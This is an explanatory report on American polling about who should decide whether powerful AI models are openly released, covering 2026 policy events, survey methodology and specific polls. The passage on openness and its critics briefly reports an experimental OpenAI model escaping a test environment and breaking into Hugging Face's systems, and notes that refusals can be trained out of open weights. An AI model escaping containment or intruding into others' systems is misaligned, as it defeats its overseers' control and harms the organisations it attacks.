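# Public opinion on who should decide whether powerful AI models are openly released

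## What is an open release, and who could decide on one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A developer can let the public use a finished model in two ways. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Pollsters often call this "open-sourcing".

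Pollsters in the United States, Britain and other countries have asked the public who should make decisions about releasing AI models, but few of their questions concern open release. Most ask about "release" in general, and a person answering is probably picturing a new version of a chatbot, which its maker could later withdraw.

### Why nobody can recall an open release

A closed release leaves enough control to withdraw a model worldwide, as an episode in June 2026 illustrates. The American developer Anthropic had just released its model Fable 5 to the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing reports that users could get round the model's safeguards, applied export controls to Fable 5 and to a stronger sibling, Mythos 5. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to shut out foreign nationals. It could not tell them from US citizens, so it switched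 both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access.

A developer cannot switch off a model once its weights are published. Moonshot could close its own website, but downloaded copies would still work, and the people holding them could pass them on. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a jointly signed industry letter of 24 July 2026 defending openness, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. A day earlier, two congressmen had introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, as Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced. It is hard to see how a developer could do that for a copy on someone else's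 computer.

Not everyone can run an openly released model on their own computer. At one byte per number, the weights of Kimi K3 fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, so most people who want to use it will rent it from a hosting company. A government can make casual use harder by putting pressure on these companies, but that doesn't undo the release of the weights, and it would have little effect on a well-funded group abroad.

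### Openness and its critics

The July letter's argument for open release is mostly economic. Open weights let a small firm build on an advanced model without training its own, which pushes prices down and spreads the gains. They also give users control. A hospital or a bank can keep its data on its own machines, and it can't lose the model because a supplier withdraws it, as Fable's customers did. Outside researchers who hold the weights can also look for flaws that a company might miss or hide. The signatories include chipmakers and cloud companies that earn more when more people run models, so they have a financial interest in open release, though that does not make the letter wrong. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, adds a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered founders in the network of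 one startup accelerator, Y Combinator, not businesses at large. He also describes a more telling case in which, by preliminary accounts, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face then investigated the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model, because the closed models it tried had blocked the work.

The case for restriction also rests on the user having the weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can train the refusals out. An expert interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) called this relatively easy and expected the risk to become significant once open models match Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for the public and given it only to a few dozen organisations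 and the government, a selection it could not have made with an open release.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a given release adds to existing dangers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risk that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. If he is right, restricting one model achieves little. But this argument is weaker for a model that can do something no earlier model could, and somebody has to judge which models those are.

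### The candidates for release authority

Release authority is the final say on whether a model may be released. The developer has it by default. Its engineers know the model best, but it also makes money from releasing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter asking the Senate to have the government, rather than developers, set safety standards.

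The most familiar alternative is pre-release approval, in which a developer cannot release a model until an outside regulator permits it, as with medicines. The objection is that the government could abuse this power. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

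Independent experts would be somewhat removed from both companies and politicians. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom favours a competitive market of independent verifiers that the government can rely on. In that design, the experts examine the model and someone else decides. A poll option worded only as "independent experts" doesn't specify whether they would advise or decide.

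A legislature would write the rules in advance and say who applies them, rather than judge models one at a time. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write such rules for any restriction on a model, including open-weight models, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override.

The last candidate, an international body, is the most remote, but the best argument for it is that open releases cross borders. When a company publishes weights in Beijing, people in Boston can download them within the hour, and no American regulator has had a say. Schnapper-Casteras makes a much more modest proposal for shared evaluation and security standards among allied democracies. Combinations of all these candidates are usual. Whether a candidate has the right to decide (normative legitimacy) is a separate question from whether the public believes it does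 (perceived legitimacy).

### Four powers that polls run together

"Regulating release" can mean at least four things.

Disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require a developer to publish information but don't restrict which models it can release. When both were still bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described their central requirement as a published safety protocol, in which the company explains how it assesses and limits risks. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* now treats both as existing state law.

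Testing means someone checks the model for dangers before release. A model that does badly can still be released unless another rule forbids it.

Setting standards means deciding what counts as a pass. The campaigners' letter is chiefly about this power, with compulsory independent audits added.

Blocking is the power to forbid the release, and only this one amounts to release authority.

A respondent who agrees that the government should test AI models before release may well also think it should be allowed to forbid a release, but a question about testing doesn't measure that. These powers also don't come in a fixed order in which each includes the one before. For example, one of the bills now in Congress would let the government block a model even if there were no binding federal standard for the model to meet.

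### The American position in December 2026

No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, whether openly or not. Instead, there are agreements with developers and a June executive order. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. Its older arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other partners. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or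 preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. The order does not distinguish between open and closed release.

The export controls on Anthropic followed ten days later. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers whom the administration approved. Representative Lori Trahan objected: "No law. No process. No oversight." CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official denied that the White House approves releases at all. Few observers seem to have believed this. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both describe the arrangement as de facto licensing. The administration kept the finished framework from the public, and in mid-October Conner (2026)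 still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

The newest commitments are voluntary too. In September six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Under deadlines the White House published on 3 December, each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who is hired by the developer and cannot stop a release has the second of the powers above but not the fourth.

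*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government block on a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
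| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval, which every advanced model would need first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary |

MONITOR is thus pre-release approval in the strict sense, and Hashim and colleagues see it as, in effect, writing current practice into law. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues compare the three on release in general and do not single out open weights.

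### Kimi K3 and the summer's argument over Chinese models

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on the 27th. In blind tests of front-end coding, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Within days, the Trump administration showed signs that it might ban the leading Chinese models, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried before. According to Lawfare, officials were considering trade restrictions on Moonshot, an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* observed that an outright ban would be nearly impossible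 to enforce against weights that people can download. That may be why the options focus on hosts and companies.

The industry answered with a letter on 24 July, signed by OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon. Anthropic is not listed as a signatory. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that banning them is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an essay in Just Security, takes a middle position, proposing that any model, open or closed, Chinese or American, be allowed into the US market if it passes safety tests.

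The July quarrel was about China as well as openness. The expert in the CFR interview thought that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open-weight models as such, and that the worry was about China, whose models are mostly open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a different complaint, that Chinese firms had copied American models by training on their outputs. Answers to a poll question about banning Chinese AI would mix views on openness, China and copying.

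### How to read a poll

To estimate what some 260 million American adults think, a pollster surveys a sample of perhaps a thousand. Today the sample often comes from an online panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys, usually for a small reward. The sample never quite matches the country, so the pollster corrects for the differences by weighting, which makes some people's answers count more than others'. Suppose adults without a degree are 60% of the population but only 45% of the sample. Each of their answers then counts 1.33 times (60/45), and each graduate's counts 0.73 times (40/55).

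Chance alone moves the result, and the margin of error states by how much. For a share p in a random sample of n people it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors either side of the true value within which 95% of samples fall. The product p(1 − p) is largest when opinion splits evenly, at 0.25, and pollsters quote that worst case. With n = 1,000 the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points.

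Weighting widens the margin of error because the result depends more on some people's answers than on others'. The design effect measures this loss of precision. At a design effect of 1.67, a thousand interviews are about as precise as 600 unweighted ones, and the margin rises to about ±4.0 points.

Comparisons between answers are even less certain. Suppose 45% of respondents would trust a government agency to decide and 40% would trust the developers. Each respondent who switches sides changes the gap by two people, so the margin of error on that five-point lead is ±5.7 points, or ±7.4 after the same weighting, and the lead could be due to chance. If the pollster gives each random half of the sample a different wording, a gap between the halves of less than about 8 points could also be due to chance.

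All these figures assume a random sample. Some panels recruit at random from lists of addresses, but others take whoever signs up, and for those the published margin of error is more a convention than a guarantee of accuracy. The margin also leaves out any error from question wording.

Whoever pays for a poll often helps write its questions. Some sponsors of AI polls campaign for regulation, and others have a financial stake in AI. A sponsor can also choose which results go into the press release. Readers can check the toplines, the published list of exact questions and overall percentages, to see whether respondents were told anything about publishing weights or only heard the word "release".

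## What do people say when asked directly about open release?

The clearest poll on open release is now more than three years old. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online from 2 to 6 September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that had published only one poll before. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it.

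AIPI paid for the poll, wrote the question and has a position on the issue. In the same press release, it promised to advocate for policies that impose "guardrails and oversight" on AI, and TIME later described it as a nonprofit that argues for "a more cautious path". Its director, Daniel Colson, presented the poll as evidence that the public is wary of powerful models becoming available to anyone. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to examine the question before interpreting the percentages.

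### The wording of the 2023 question

*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) reprints AIPI's question in full. AIPI first told respondents that there was a debate about open source models, which it defined as models where "the code that created the model is public", so that anyone can use and alter them. It then presented an argument from each side. Supporters say that open-sourcing "democratizes AI" and spreads its power and benefits among the masses instead of leaving them with a few entities. Opponents say that the models are increasingly dangerous, that "bad actors" could use them to make biological weapons or propaganda, and that powerful models should be kept under control. AIPI then asked, "What do you think? Should we open-source powerful AI models?"

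The definition is wrong, strictly speaking, because it describes the training program instead of the weights. Someone who had only the program would still need to collect the data and pay for the training. AIPI acknowledged this in a note under its press release, explaining that it had simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision" because most respondents probably would not know the term "weights".

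That seems a fair description of the drawback. Respondents also heard that anyone could use and alter the models, which is the consequence that matters, and most probably answered with that in mind. Still, AIPI could have written, plainly and accurately, that the company puts the finished model online for anyone to download.

The question's omissions probably matter more. AIPI did not tell respondents that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, which might well have increased opposition. Nor did it mention lower prices, privacy or the chance for outsiders to find flaws, any of which might have increased support. The two arguments it did include are about equally long, but one is an abstract claim about democracy and the other mentions biological weapons.

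### "Two to one"

AIPI's headline was that voters oppose open-sourcing "by 2:1 margin". The arithmetic is right, since 47/23 = 2.04. It leaves out the 30% who, as Aaronson reports, answered that they did not know. Among people who took a side, the share opposed is

47 / (47 + 23) = 67%

but these people number only about 780 of the 1,118. Of everyone asked, slightly under half were opposed. With AIPI's published margin of error of ±3.2 points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 50%, so the poll cannot establish that a majority of voters were against open release. It does establish that more were against than for. The gap is 24 points, and the margin of error on a gap of that size is roughly ±5.

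If the undecided had to choose, opponents would need only a little more than a tenth of them to reach a majority, while supporters would need nine-tenths. So the public is unlikely to have favoured open release, at least after hearing these two arguments. But AIPI's description of the whole poll as showing "a clear consensus" for intervention does not fit this question, on which three in ten people had no answer even after reading a definition and a case for each side.

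When the same poll asked whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, 71% chose caution and 29% did not. Those figures add up to 100%, so respondents seem not to have had a "don't know" option. If AIPI had asked about open-sourcing the same way, and the undecided had split like everyone else, it could have reported that two-thirds of voters were opposed.

A more basic limitation is that the poll provides very little evidence about whom people wanted to decide. AIPI asked whether "we" should open-source powerful models, and "we" could mean the companies, the government or the country at large. A voter who said no might have wanted a law against open release, or might have thought that companies should keep their models closed but be free to choose. A voter who said yes might have favoured open release in general but still wanted a regulator to check each model first, rather than leaving the decision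 to the developer.

### The two polls of 2024

AIPI polled on the subject twice more in the summer of 2024, just before and just after the Republican convention, and each time gave the results exclusively to a news outlet.

In late June, AIPI surveyed 1,040 Americans, with a margin of error of ±3.4 points. TIME reported that the results suggest voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, which it explained as companies releasing their models' source code. TIME gave no percentage for this, so the claim is weak evidence. It did report that three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. AIPI described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This question was about release in general, not open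 release specifically. Since the description mentioned the dangerous use, it is surprising that a quarter of each party did not choose the careful approach.

In the same survey, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. This bears on open release because publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country, so an export ban that covered downloads would forbid the open release of any model it applied to. Few respondents can have had this in mind, and they were more likely picturing a sale to a Chinese company.

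The July poll of nearly 1,000 people covered Donald Trump's plans for AI if he won the election. Robertson (2024) describes it in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, an edition of Politico's newsletter Digital Future Daily. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had defended open-source AI as a remedy for political bias in big technology companies' models, and AIPI tested that idea in two ways.

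In the first, respondents chose between a more secure kind of model that would guard against competition from China and a less secure kind that might be better for free speech. They preferred the more secure kind by 43 points. Robertson concluded that people "clearly worried much more about China" and that the free-speech argument for open source persuaded few of them.

The question can't support that conclusion, because one option combined competition with China and security, while the other combined free speech and insecurity. Someone who wanted AI to be safe but didn't care about China would have picked the same option as a China hawk. The sample evidently included many such people, since the same respondents favored safety by 15 points when AIPI asked whether Trump should prioritize keeping ahead of China or keeping Americans safe from AI. To learn what voters thought of the free-speech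 argument, AIPI would have had to offer a choice between open and closed models that were equally secure. Many advocates of open release would also reject the premise that open models are less secure, since they think outside scrutiny makes them safer.

In the other result, only 31% agreed with Vance about open source as an answer to bias. This is not the share of Americans who support open models. The figure seems to describe Trump voters rather than the whole sample, because Robertson gives it in a parenthesis just after some of their results. He also doesn't report how many disagreed. On the neighbouring question, about easing environmental rules on power generation for AI, Trump voters split 33% to 37%, with 30% unsure, and a similar split on open source would be close to a tie. A voter might also support open release to save money or protect privacy while doubting that it does anything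 about bias.

The low figure does not seem to come from a lack of concern about bias. In AIPI's September 2023 poll, almost three times as many voters thought AI models leaned liberal as thought they leaned conservative. A fair number of people may have shared Vance's complaint without seeing how publishing the models would help.

### Polls since 2024

A search of mostly American news and websites found no public poll from 2025 or 2026 with a direct question about open release, even after the argument over Kimi K3 in July 2026. Such a poll may exist, since several large polling organisations asked Americans about AI this autumn. But in late September, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what the American government should do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention", which seems true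 of both politicians and pollsters.

Recent polls tend to ask about release in general. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), for instance, 80% of adults supported giving the federal government the authority to block a risky system. Respondents could have had either open or closed release in mind.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has continued to ask about adversaries. Its closest question to open release, in *AIPI Toplines* from January 2025, was about banning the export of powerful models. Respondents read that Chinese access to American models was dangerous and that terrorists could use such models in cyber and biological attacks. They also read the objections, including that export controls would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". Support for a ban was 63%, the same as in June 2024. The mention of a risk to open source therefore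 does not seem to have put many people off, though it came at the end of a list of objections, with no explanation of what an open source model was.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about open release again in June 2026, in a survey mainly about computer chips, reported in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). AIPI sponsored all of the questions below.

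| Date | What respondents chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Making it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries, or not | 63% to 14% |
| July 2024 | More secure models that protect against China, or less secure ones that might protect free speech | First option ahead by 43 points |
| January 2025 | Keeping powerful models from America's enemies, or giving developers freedom to innovate | 52% to 27% |
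| January 2025 | Making it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries, or not, after arguments on both sides | 63% to 15% |
| June 2026 | Keeping powerful AI from adversaries, or accelerating innovation | Two-thirds to 21% |

The 52% in January 2025 and the two-thirds in June 2026 don't establish a trend, because the questions were worded differently and the later survey covered only likely voters. The table shows that Americans reliably choose security when a pollster offers it as the alternative to innovation or free speech. Most oppose open release if it means handing American technology to China.

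That was a reasonable way to describe open release in 2024, but it is much less reasonable now. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, according to Hedlin, who gives GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. Krikorian of Mozilla, quoted in Fortune (2026), says the open frontier is "becoming increasingly Chinese-built". Refusing to publish American weights keeps nothing from the people who made Kimi K3. American companies are also increasingly using Chinese open models because they are cheaper, Axios reported in July.

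A voter who opposed open release in 2024 because of China could therefore support or oppose it today. She might want American companies to release more models so that American businesses can build on something other than Chinese ones, which is roughly Hedlin's position. Or she might want to keep the Chinese models out. A voter who was worried about biological weapons in 2023 has more reason to worry now. Open models were far behind the best closed ones at the time of the early polls, but Hedlin cites an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute that the gap in cyber capabilities had shrunk to between four and seven months by July 2026. The old polls don't show how many opponents had each reason, so we can't update their results without polling people again.

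### The government's consultation of 2024

In early 2024, the US government asked the public directly about open release, and most of those who replied favoured it.

President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to consult the public on powerful models "for which the model weights are widely available". NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy. It published a notice and took comments from 20 February to 27 March 2024. The notice contained nine main questions, or 52 counting sub-questions, on the benefits and risks of open weights and what the government should do about them. Anyone could reply online, by post or by phone.

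A few weeks later, the policy writer Dean Ball analysed the replies in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. For *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, he gave all 332 comments, more than half a million words, to two AI models and asked where the commenters stood. Both models estimated that about 80% were broadly in favour of openness. Ball did not check this by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70–30. He favoured openness and had submitted a comment. But Aaronson, who had no such stake and studied the consultation in order to criticise it, also found that most commenters supported open-source systems, often while listing the risks. It therefore seems that a majority favoured openness, though the exact share is uncertain.

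The poll and the consultation seem to conflict. In the poll, 23% of voters supported open release, while 70 or 80% of commenters did in the consultation.

This is mostly because of who replied. Aaronson removed the duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 comments by sender. Individuals sent 241 of them, companies 30, universities and think tanks 25, non-profits 17 and trade associations 9. Most of the individuals had a direct stake, such as computer scientists, engineers, artists and teachers, and very few wrote only as consumers. About a third of the individuals were anonymous, and many of these strongly supported open source.

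A small calculation shows how much this kind of self-selection can do. Suppose that voters were divided exactly as in AIPI's poll, that people without a view stayed silent, and that each supporter of open release had a chance *s* of sending a comment and each opponent a chance *o*. The ratio of favourable to unfavourable comments would be

(23 × *s*) / (47 × *o*)

This comes out at 80 to 20 if *s*/*o* is 4 × 47/23, or about 8.2, so the two results are compatible if a supporter was about eight times as likely as an opponent to write in. With Ball's own estimate of 70 to 30, the factor is just under five.

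The 241 individuals who wrote in amount to fewer than one in a million American adults. When an activity is that rare, a modest difference in motivation can produce a very large difference in rates. A programmer who works with open models every day stood to lose something definite if the government restricted them, and had probably heard about the notice from colleagues. An opponent's stake was a small share of a risk that everybody runs, and few people will read 52 questions in a federal notice for that. Aaronson cites the economist Mancur Olson, who described how citizens save their limited time and energy for the few issues they care about deeply.

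YouGov's respondents are volunteers too, but they joined its panel to take surveys on any topic, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Weighting can then correct much of the imbalance in age, education and other characteristics. It could not make NTIA's commenters representative of the public, because they differed from the public in their interest in the issue NTIA was asking about.

The rest of the gap arises because the two exercises measured different things. AIPI asked for a yes or no on "powerful" models. In the count of comments, favouring openness largely meant opposing a government ban or severe restrictions, and Ball notes that many of these commenters thought the most advanced models should be closed at first and openly released after a lag. Someone with that view could consistently have answered no to AIPI's question. OpenAI, for example, told NTIA that it believed in the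 promise of open-source AI and had published the weights of some of its own models, but that closed release had let it deal with risks discovered later, often in ways that published weights would have made impossible.

A percentage of comments is hard to interpret, because the US Chamber of Commerce and an anonymous hobbyist count as one each, and some people sent in tweets or artwork. A consultation can show what the arguments are and who holds them, so Ball's account of the comments is more useful than his percentage. The American Civil Liberties Union and the National Association of Manufacturers both favoured openness, and nearly all the organisations that wanted bans or severe restrictions were non-profits concerned with AI safety. Ball took this as evidence that openness should be the default and that the burden of proof was on those who would change it. But he was relying on the opinions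 of organised groups, and AIPI's poll, which was already public, gave no reason to think that voters at large agreed.

Ball's view has since become more complicated. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

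### What NTIA did with the comments

NTIA's July 2024 report found that open weights bring more participants into AI research, reduce the control of a few large developers and let people use models without sharing their data. It recommended no restrictions for now and proposed that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This was close to what most commenters wanted, but further from what the voters AIPI surveyed had said they wanted ten months earlier.

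It is impossible to tell whether the comments influenced the outcome. Aaronson's main complaint is that the report barely referred to them. She also says NTIA did little to find commenters beyond the usual ones. Its head, Alan Davidson, announced the review in a speech to a technology policy group in December 2023, and focused on it in another speech at a Washington think tank on 21 March, six days before the deadline. She found no sign of round tables or other outreach, though she concedes that NTIA might have held some without publicising them. When she tried to interview the staff about this, they agreed to a discussion and then cancelled it.

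Aaronson's two criticisms are in tension. If the commenters were as unrepresentative as she shows, NTIA was right not to treat a majority of them as a mandate, and reporting that "80% of the public favour open weights" would have been worse than ignoring the count. But NTIA could still have set out the main arguments, said who had made them and explained which it accepted, so that commenters whose arguments it rejected would at least have known why. Aaronson suggests that the government look for methods that reach a broader cross-section of people, and mentions the citizens' assemblies on AI that France and Taiwan have convened, where randomly selected members of the public are invited to learn about the subject before giving their views.

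### A survey of businesses for Meta

Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models and has run advertisements on the benefits of open-source AI, paid the research company Public First for a survey to inform a report on the subject. Adam Drummond of Public First describes it as an online survey of businesses, so it is more like the consultation than AIPI's polls. A company that can run a free model on its own machines saves money, while most of the harm from someone misusing the same model would fall on other people. Business owners can report reliably on whether open models are useful to them, but they are a small part of the public and have a stake in whether Meta should be the one to decide about publishing its next model.

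## How many Americans want approval before release?

Pollsters have rarely asked about open release, so most of the evidence on who should decide comes from questions about releasing AI models in general. Americans answered many of these in 2025 and 2026, and large majorities favoured some outside control in nearly all of them. None of the questions described below mentions publishing a model's weights. The controls they ask about also differ in how much power they would take from the developer, so a figure of 80 or 90% is hard to interpret without knowing which control the question described.

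Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is the most useful poll because it asked the same people about disclosure, testing and blocking. Verasight, which sells survey research, paid for the poll itself and questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of ±2.8 points. Respondents could strongly support, support, oppose or strongly oppose each proposal, but could not answer that they were unsure.

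### Disclosure

In that survey, 89% supported a rule that AI companies must "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest models, including 55% who supported it strongly. Older people were more supportive. Among those aged 65 and over, 63% were strongly in favour and 4% opposed, compared with 47% and 17% of those under 30.

Under such a rule, a company could still publish an alarming test result and release the model the next day. Some of the 89% may want only disclosure, while others may consider it a minimum.

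### Testing

The same share, 89%, supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Verasight did not specify what would happen if the evaluators found something dangerous. Many respondents presumably assumed that a bad review would stop the release, but under the wording a company could still release the system.

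Some of these supporters might have been content with voluntary testing, which Verasight did not offer as an option. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that asked the Senate for government safety standards, did offer it in a poll of Republican voters. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% preferred a mandatory process, 17% thought companies should test voluntarily, and 12% would release the technology without prior testing. So 88% wanted some kind of testing, close to the 87% of Republicans who supported Verasight's proposal. The match could be a coincidence, since the questions were different. But about one Republican in six may support compulsory review when the only alternative is to oppose it, even though voluntary testing would satisfy them.

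Support is also lower when respondents hear about a rule's possible downsides. In the June edition of AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), support ranged from 59% to 78% across questions on testing, review and "guardrails", most of which included objections.

### Standards

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, polled 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025, with a margin of error of ±2.4 points. Asked to choose between two positions, 86% said that developers "should be required to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models", while 7% said that developers should "determine for themselves whether their models are safe enough" and 8% were not sure (*National AI Toplines*, 2025).

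The result is very lopsided, and the "not sure" option makes it more credible. But the alternative was very unattractive because it left everything to companies that few respondents trusted. Demand Progress had also just asked whether respondents trusted technology companies to prioritise safety (12% did) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% thought so). People who had just given those answers were unlikely to say that the companies should judge their own models. Most of the other questions were about a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and they encouraged Democrats to oppose it.

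Quinnipiac University, which had no campaign to run, got the same figure, which is reassuring. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its national poll of adults released on 30 September 2026, found 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed. Unlike Demand Progress, Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback. But it asked about companies that are developing AI, and did not ask about requiring them to meet the standards before a release.

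Neither question specifies who would have the authority to release a model. "National" standards could come from Congress, a federal agency or an industry body with official backing, and "independent" standards could come from almost anyone outside the company. Neither pollster said who would judge whether a model meets the standards, and a developer that certified its own model would keep most of its current power over release.

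The AI Policy Institute asked a similar question in places where the 2026 midterm elections were expected to be close. It surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts in January and 3,969 in eight states in February. Its *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% in both surveys supported "regulatory guardrails", while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. The institute's sister organisation lobbies for AI legislation. The comparison is also not very informative, because someone who wants only a mild rule would still have picked guardrails over no regulation.

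### Blocking a release

The last proposal in Verasight's polling would let the federal government stop an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk". Support was 80% (81% in some of the company's write-ups, apparently because of rounding). Strong support fell to 45%, and opposition rose to 19%.

This is the only item of the three that would take release authority from the developer, yet support for it was just nine points lower than for disclosure. Most Americans may want the government to have this power, or the condition in the question may have raised support. The question assumes that somebody has already found a risk, without saying who or how serious it is, so respondents who objected had to defend releasing a system known to be risky. Nearly every powerful model poses some risk, so a government that took the wording literally could block them all, and it is doubtful that 80%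 of Americans want that.

A power to block releases is weaker than a requirement for pre-release approval, which would keep a developer from releasing a model that nobody has examined. The difference is large when an agency is short of staff or a developer does not tell it about upcoming models. Verasight's question does not distinguish between the two.

A second question in the survey gives a much lower figure. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% thought that the government should "generally have the final say", 15% would leave it to the companies and 35% were not sure. The option for the companies came with a reason, that they understand the technology better than regulators, and the option for the government came with none. That may have cost the government a few points. But most of the distance between 80% and 49% could come simply from allowing people to be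 unsure. Among those who chose a side, the government's share is

49 / (49 + 15) = 77%

which is close to 80%. So perhaps half of Americans have a definite view that the government should prevail, and a further quarter or more will agree to a federal block if they have to answer.

Two other polls come closer to asking about approval in the strict sense. One, by the polling firm Bullfinch Group, surveyed 2,000 adults from 6 to 11 September 2025, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points. It asked whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 76% answered yes, 12% answered no and 12% were unsure. Support was slightly higher among registered voters (79%), and the topline results give no breakdown by party. Under such a rule, somebody would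 have to accept or reject the proof and would therefore have authority over releases, but the question didn't say who. It also followed a question about whether people could use AI to develop weapons or blackmail users, which may have made respondents more worried.

The other is a survey of 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts that are politically competitive. The Program for Public Consultation, a research centre at the University of Maryland, ran it between 27 May and 25 June 2026, using panels that people join voluntarily. The survey asked about a test for new programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, such as whether to hire them, give them a loan or pay an insurance claim. The test would check for unintended bias, weak data protection and breaches of regulations, according to the Program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). The Washington Examiner's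 *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* described the survey more broadly, as showing support for a government-designed test "to ensure that AI models are safe".

Support for this test ranged from 71% to 85% across the states and districts, and a national survey by the same centre in February found 78%. Much of the spread between places is probably chance, since the margin of error reached ±7.6 points in some of them. The proposal resembles pre-release approval, because a program that fails the test can't go into use. But a person could easily want the government to check hiring software for bias and have no opinion on whether a company may publish a model that can find flaws in other people's computers. In the same surveys, 75 to 83% favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI, recommend policy and enforce regulation. Such an agency might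 approve releases, though the centre didn't ask about that.

### Party and the general mood

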